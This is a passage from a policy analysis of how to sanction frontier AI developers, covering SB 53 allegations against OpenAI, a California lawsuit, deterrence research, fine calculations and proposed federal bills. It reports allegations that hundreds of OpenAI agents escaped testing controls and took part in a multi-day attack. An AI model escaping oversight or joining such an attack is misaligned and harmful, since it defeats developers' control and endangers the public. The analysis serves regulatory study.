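OpenAI may well have meant this all along. But if a developer can wait until it releases a model to decide what its framework means, the framework hardly restricts it. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often choose the reading that is worse for whoever wrote it. California could treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers a good reason to write them clearly.

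The second allegation, in September, is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published a separate document to meet the law's requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework. It promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and to place it in one of three tiers for each:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The Midas Project found no such tiers in OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 release or GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

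OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework and described the newer document as explaining how its existing practices meet legal requirements. This answer is weak on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, which the attorney general could check by requesting the records.

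The attorney general has not publicly brought a case over any of these releases. If he sued and proved one violation for each of the three models in the September allegation, the fines could total at most $3 million.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office subpoenaed OpenAI for more information at the end of that month and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

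The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, missed or ignored signs over the preceding weeks that agents were getting out, and told the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

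The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. These laws probably suit the case better than SB 53, which provides only for fines. The state is also asking for an injunction and for the nuisance to be ended, so a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to show that OpenAI violated a specific provision of its framework. SB 53 may still matter, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

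A drawback of the older laws for developers, though, is that public nuisance is a broad concept, so OpenAI could not have looked up in advance how much monitoring would be enough to avoid creating one. The order against Anthropic had a more serious version of this problem. An important difference is that, in OpenAI's case, a judge will hear both sides before ordering anything.

OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. In September it announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models more quickly. No regulator had penalized it by then, so the publicity and the threat of penalties seem to have been enough to prompt some changes. Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the changes work, and an injunction that required independent checks would help.

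### New York's higher fine for repeat violations

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on large developers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

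The higher maximum is meant for repeat offenders, but it will matter only if the state has established a first violation. Governments often settle without establishing one, as the United States did with Wilson. If New York settles its first case against a developer this way, the company could argue that its next violation should count as its first.

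## How large and how certain a sanction on an AI developer would need to be

California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and the EU can fine one up to 3 percent of its yearly turnover. Whether either penalty would stop a developer from skipping a required test depends on what the developer would gain by skipping it and how likely the regulator is to find out. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI companies, but a fair amount of research covers how other companies respond to laws, fines and inspections.

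### What deters companies in general

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 80 results from 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Neither laws alone nor punitive sanctions alone had a significant effect on offending by companies. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, did reduce it, though not in every type of study. Only combinations of several measures worked consistently, on both companies and individuals.

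Even the combinations had small effects. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier report by the same team, used a somewhat different set of results. It found a correlation of 0.11 between combined measures and less offending by companies, which would explain only about 1 percent of the variation in offending. For punitive sanctions the correlation was 0.08, which could be chance. The findings on regulatory policy conflicted. Eight results that compared groups of companies showed a large reduction in offending, while 18 based on correlations showed a slight association with more offending.

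These reviews are weak evidence that fines fail. Most of the studies looked at a single point in time, so they cannot separate the effect of penalties on offending from regulators' tendency to penalize the worst offenders, which could hide a real deterrent effect. But the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects, which suggests some exaggeration. "Corporate crime" also ranges from a missing report to price-fixing, and the team later warned about pooling such different offenses in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018). The research organization 3ie, in an evidence map, rates its confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues as low.

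The evidence on pollution is more encouraging. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed mostly American studies and concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduced later violations, both at the plant concerned and at others, and also lowered emissions. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*, plants covered by the clean air and water laws responded about as much to inspections as to civil or criminal enforcement. Some plants that already complied cut their emissions further when a neighboring plant was fined.

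Regulators probably do better with pollution because they visit often and can measure what comes out of a pipe. The US Environmental Protection Agency carried out 19,000 inspections in fiscal 2011. Its enforcement that year required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control, more than 100 times the $168 million they paid in fines. Requiring an AI developer to pay for secure test facilities might similarly cost it much more than a fine would. But *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey, cautions that deterrence does not fully explain what companies do about pollution.

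### When a small fine makes things worse

A fine can also increase the behavior it is meant to stop. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centers began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six centers rose from an average of 8 a week per center to about 16. When the centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later, the average did not fall back, and it was about 19 in the last four weeks of the study. Late pick-ups did not rise in this way at the four centers without a fine.

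Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the day-care center might have excluded their child. Afterwards, they had reason to think that $3 was the worst they could expect. A frontier developer could draw much the same conclusion from a published maximum penalty of $1 million.

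The comparison has limits. Picking up a child late is a minor offense that staff always notice, and Gneezy and Rustichini thought a very large fine would probably have worked. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pick-ups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine fell from 159 a month to 96 in the year after the town introduced fines. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents and explained the burden on staff, so it is hard to say which feature mattered most. In a survey reported in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020), fines deterred people in the ordinary way, though survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior.

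The French design would work better for sanctioning AI developers than the Israeli one, because a fine that grows with the length of the breach and the developer's revenue is harder to treat as a fee, especially if the regulator can also suspend the model.

### Companies that offend repeatedly

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. Many companies offended occasionally, some often and others never. Kluin and colleagues suggest looking at which rules a repeat offender breaks. A company that keeps breaking the same rule may lack the expertise to follow it, while one that breaks many different rules more likely has a problem with its culture or structure. Training might help the first company but would probably do little for the second.

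Fines may deter large companies less than smaller ones. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, a study of American public companies, found that repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. The study offers this as a potential explanation for rising recidivism. This may be part of the explanation, but large companies also do more things that can break a rule, so they would reoffend more often even if fines were proportionate. The study concludes that fines alone are unlikely to deter companies enough.

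Antitrust law may be an exception. According to PYMNTS's *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (2026), the United States appears to have had no repeat antitrust offenders since 1999, and penalties on companies and individuals have increased significantly. That record depends on a narrow definition of repeat offending. Hausfeld's *99 Antitrust Problems* describes scholars who would also count companies that collude in several markets, or that offend again after the period in which a previous conviction counts. Even on the narrow definition, the effect of larger corporate fines is hard to separate from that of sending executives to prison.

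### What the penalties would cost Anthropic

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), which drew on a securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

The largest possible fine under the EU AI Act depends on the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, which presumably means the year before the decision. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If the other quarters of that year were similar, a fine imposed on Anthropic in December 2026 could reach about $170 million, less than one day of its current revenue.

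A fine imposed in January 2027 would depend on turnover in 2026. The growth rates in the filing imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters. If the fourth quarter matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the largest possible fine will be about $1.5 billion, roughly nine times the maximum for a fine imposed in 2026.

The cost of a suspension is harder to estimate. Suppose a regulator takes one product line offline for 18 days, the length of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, and that this line brings in an assumed 30 percent of the company's revenue. The company would lose about $1 billion in revenue if none of the line's customers switched to its other models and all of them returned afterwards. Customers who switched to its other models would reduce the loss, and customers who left for a competitor would increase it.

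To estimate the gain from a breach, suppose a new model would add 10 percent to revenue, or $18.5 million a day, and the developer can release it early by skipping a required test. The table gives the expected penalty for two chances of being caught and sanctioned. The figure in brackets is the head start that would earn the developer the same amount. With any longer head start, the developer would profit from the breach on average.

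| Sanction | Cost if caught | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Expected penalty at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million (8 minutes) | $0.8 million (1 hour) |
| 3% of 2025 turnover | $170 million | $17 million (22 hours) | $136 million (7 days) |
| 18-day suspension | $1 billion | $100 million (5 days) | $800 million (43 days) |
| 3% of 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | $150 million (8 days) | $1.2 billion (65 days) |

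If the regulator catches only one breach in ten, even the largest of these sanctions makes a breach unprofitable only when the head start it gives the developer is about a week or less. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 80 percent has the same effect as making the fine eight times larger. An eightfold increase would bring the EU's maximum fine to 24 percent of turnover, which legislators would be much less likely to accept than a bigger inspection team.

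A head start of 30 days is worth about $550 million in this example. Under the same rule, a regulator that catches 80 percent of breaches needs a penalty of about $700 million to deter a breach that gains that head start. A regulator that catches 10 percent needs $5.5 billion, or 11 percent of estimated 2026 turnover. The EU's maximum fine would be enough only if the chance of being caught were above about 37 percent. California's maximum for a single violation would not be enough even if the state caught every breach.

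The chance of detection is unknown. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are ever detected. At that rate, the EU's maximum fine would be slightly too small to deter the 30-day head start. For AI, the chance probably varies widely with the type of breach. Anyone can notice that a developer released a model without a required report, but only people with access to its systems can notice that it ignored a test result during training.

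A company's own estimate of its chance of getting caught also matters. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* cites research suggesting that would-be offenders mostly underestimate this chance, although that research concerns individuals and street crime.

These figures count all extra revenue as gain, but serving more customers requires more computing power, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. However, early revenue may be the smaller part of what a developer gains. If the new model helps its engineers build the next one sooner, the head start could be worth far more than a month of sales. A regulator that based its fines on early revenue alone would probably set them too low.

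### Discounts for companies that confess

A regulator can learn of more breaches by rewarding companies that report their own. In May 2025, for example, the US Justice Department promised not to charge companies that report themselves, cooperate fully and fix the problem. Under a more recent policy, the federal prosecutor in Manhattan lets companies that self-report fraud avoid prosecution and fines, even if senior leaders were involved or the press had already exposed the fraud.

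Admati and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that giving companies a large discount on fines for reporting their own misconduct can cause more total harm than giving no discount, even though the misconduct ends sooner. In their model, shareholders set a manager's pay to maximize profits after any fines, and the manager then decides how much misconduct to engage in. A large discount makes misconduct more profitable, so the company may do more of it before reporting itself.

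The model assumes that misconduct is profitable despite the penalties, which the table suggests could easily be true of a frontier developer. But an AI regulator needs self-reports, because developers often have the only records of what their models did in a test. The best compromise is probably a reduced penalty for self-reporting that still takes away the developer's gain. In the 30-day example, a developer that promptly reported the breach would pay about $550 million, and one that hid it would pay several times as much.

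Fines on executives have a similar weakness in the model, because the company can offset the risk by giving them a larger share of the profits or paying for insurance. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence is harder to offset.

### Licensed assessors and emergency orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would mainly make breaches easier to detect. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models used only internally. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. An assessor with that kind of access at Cruise could have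 compared the company's written crash reports with its video.

The fines in the bill are much weaker. A developer that refused to let the assessor in would owe up to $1 million a day, which is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue and adds up to at most $365 million a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which is a more serious threat.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary therefore could not suspend a model just because its developer had skipped a required test. For most violations, the developer would face only the small fines and a court order.

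A company that defied a suspension would owe up to $10 million a day. The suspended product line in the earlier example brings in about $55 million a day, so the company could pay the fine and keep most of that revenue. The prison term of up to ten years for people who willfully violate the order is a far better deterrent. An order would also usually cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's answers, which would make it harder for the company to keep what it gained.

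The bill would fix several faults of the June order against Anthropic. The Secretary would have to state in writing what the risk was and what would end the suspension. A first order would lapse after 45 days at most unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, and the company could get a hearing within 30 days of asking. However, the company could not challenge the order in court until the Secretary issued the final one, except on constitutional grounds. In the same example, 45 days offline would cost about $2.5 billion in revenue, which is more than the largest EU fine and a large loss if the order turned out to be mistaken.

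The main risk with licensed assessors is capture, where they come to serve the companies they assess. Each developer would choose and pay its own assessor, so a lenient one might attract more business. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and an assessor could lose its licence if it approved a model with inadequate safeguards. But it would be immune from lawsuits over the catastrophic risks of models it had assessed, unless it committed willful misconduct. Commerce could remove much of the incentive to be lenient by assigning assessors to developers and charging the developers a standard fee.

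The bill largely spares small companies. Its basic duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer needs a licensed assessor only if, over three years, it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a small company later found a cheap way to train a dangerous model, Congress would have to change the law before an assessor could examine the model.

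### Blocking a training run, or banning it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that he wants the government to be able to block risky training. He also proposed outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

A government that blocks a run in time does not need a penalty larger than the gain, because the developer never gets the gain. But the government has to know about the run before it starts. This is a good reason to put evaluators inside the laboratories, and they would be even more important for enforcing the waiting period. If breaking the waiting period brought the next model forward by 60 to 90 days, the gain in the earlier example would be $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion. To deter that with the EU's maximum fine, a regulator would have to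 catch at least three in four violations, which would be hard from outside because nobody there can see which model helped to write a developer's code.

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A leading company does stand to gain from rules that newer rivals cannot afford to follow. But the waiting period would set back the leading companies most, since their rivals could use it to catch up. Mandatory assessments would more plausibly entrench them, unless smaller developers are exempt, as they mostly are in the FRONTIER Act.

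The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The best argument for a ban is that no expected penalty, however large, can make up for irreversible harm.

It is hard to define which systems a ban should cover. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, every leading developer would be breaking the law from the day it took effect, and officials could choose which of them to pursue. Commerce's treatment of Anthropic in June shows why companies would worry about selective enforcement. A ban with a precise test, such as a score on a named evaluation, would leave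 less room for political misuse, though developers could then train models to stay just below the threshold.

### Review boards with a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* cites institutional review boards (IRBs) as one precedent for controlling military uses of AI research. It proposes committees at universities and funders that could block a project's transfer or deployment if the project met a condition set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military use. The proposal includes appeals and protection from retaliation, and it would give people from the communities most likely to be harmed the same say as technical experts.

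The paper argues that restraint has to bind everyone, because an institution that turns down military money on its own loses out to one that accepts it. It also warns of "ethics laundering", in which an organization documents its concerns thoroughly and then carries on as before. The Zurich researchers did something like this when they cited their committee's advice as approval but did not follow it.

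In a simple model in the paper's appendix, adding a veto to a chain of six decision-makers raises the enforceable share of responsibility from about 13 percent to 100 percent. These numbers depend on the paper's assumptions, including that everyone obeys the veto. That assumption does not always hold for IRBs, since HHS has found institutions where an official delayed or reversed a suspension that the IRB had voted for.

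A review board could make sanctions on AI developers more certain. If every large training run needed the board's approval, an unapproved run would be a violation in itself, and the regulator would not have to prove that it was dangerous. But the board would need to see the training logs as well as the plan, because institutional review boards (IRBs) have often failed to learn what researchers did after approval. The board should also be external to the company. Duke University let two officials whose work depended on research funding vote on its IRB, and employees who own shares in an AI company would have a much larger stake in the board's decisions.

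### Whether developers would leave

Uber responded to California's sanction by moving its cars to Arizona, and a frontier developer might respond to a strict law by training abroad. It could not move everything as easily, because data centers are fixed in place. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Renting computing power abroad for a single training run would be easier, but the developer would not escape the EU's fine or the FRONTIER Act while it kept its European and American customers.

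Detecting a breach abroad would be harder, because American or European inspectors may not be allowed into a foreign data center. A regulator could therefore bar a developer from selling a model until it hands over the complete training records, including those from abroad.
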